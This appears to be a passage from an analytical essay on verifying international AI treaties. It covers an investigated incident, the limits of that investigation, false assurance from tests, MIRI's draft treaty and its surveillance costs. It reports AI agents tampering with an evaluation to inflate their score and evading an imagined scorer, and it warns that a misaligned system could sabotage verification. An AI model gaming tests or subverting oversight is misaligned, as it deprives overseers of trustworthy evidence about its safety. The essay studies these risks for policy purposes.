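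Verification can still help. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because the agents wrote down their plans and could not change the original records. States could require developers to keep such records where the system under test cannot write to them, and inspectors could check that they do. Protected hardware would also make the score harder to change, though it would help less if the agent had to use tools and servers outside that hardware, as many tests of real abilities require.

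The incident is strong evidence that systems can tamper with an evaluation in pursuit of a score, but much weaker evidence that they would hide a long-term plan from their developers. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mainly concerned about a scorer they believed would disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI had not built the check the agents were trying to fool.

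The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week. The investigation did not cover earlier unsanctioned message boards during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

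The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". A treaty body would face the same pressure on a larger scale. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system could sabotage the verification regime it was supposed to protect if that served its goals. They also expect attacks on the regime to get stronger. Security planners now treat an operation by about 1,000 people over several years as the most serious threat, but a state might use 100,000 AI systems instead once AI matches human experts.

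### What verification could make worse

A test that works as designed can still do harm if people trust it too much. If 10 of 100 models are misaligned and a test catches half of those, 95 models pass, and 5 of them are misaligned. A model that passes has just over a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, down from 10, which is a useful reduction but far from a guarantee of safety. If the pass led developers to give their models more freedom or spend less on other precautions, the underlying risk could rise. If it rose from 10 per cent to more than 20, the developers would be in more danger with the test than without it.

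False assurance may also come from the people who read the evidence. Algorism, a small project whose essay AI systems helped to draft, points out that in many of the failures imagined in *AI 2040*, the monitoring works but regulators defer too much to companies, or officials approve safety cases because they want the project to succeed. Outside fiction, Dong also expects politics to remain a factor even with good verification. One remedy is to report a test's estimated miss rate alongside every score. Officials would find it harder to present a pass as a guarantee if the certificate showed that the test misses about half of all failures.

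Concentration of power is a harder problem, because some of the safety comes from having fewer developers. In the example, two careful developers together have a 19 per cent chance of disaster, while one alone has a 10 per cent chance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions a possible joint international project that would be the only legal place for some kinds of advanced AI development. Inspectors would then mostly check that nobody else was building such systems, and whoever ran the project would have no competitor.

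MIRI's draft gives most of the control to two governments. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and perhaps the only ones, and the council would decide by unanimous consent. Signatories could use cyberattacks or bombing against a project that other measures had failed to stop. The details of tests on new models would stay secret unless the technical body's director decided that releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for dangerous abilities, but citizens of other countries would have little way to judge whether the two powers were using the threat of superintelligence as an excuse.

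MIRI acknowledges that governments could misuse the treaty's powers but thinks that the present course is worse. It says that without a treaty, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This comparison supports the treaty less than it seems to, because it assumes that somebody aligns a superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely under present conditions. If alignment fails, nobody will be in control, and the case for the treaty is that it prevents extinction rather than tyranny. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would have to weigh the power the treaty gives governments more evenly against the power those few people might hold without it.

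Surveillance would grow as training AI took less computing power. MIRI's limit of 16 chips affects almost no households today. Each of those chips has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit to the equivalent of two to six home computers within three years to maintain the same protection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes limits on sales of consumer hardware, and possibly mandatory monitoring, among its options.

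MIRI calls monitoring home computers undesirable and hopes to avoid it by stopping research that makes training cheaper. That would shift surveillance from households to the researchers, and MIRI estimates there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence on them and decide which subjects they could work on. Scher and Thiergart see promise in tracking such people but say it raises concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

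Restricting what researchers may publish would also do harm, because outside scientists are the people most likely to notice that an agreed test is flawed. A treaty that silenced them would increase the danger of false assurance. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant wanted penalties for spreading new ideas about machine learning. One of the scenario's writers replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and the developers' safety cases.
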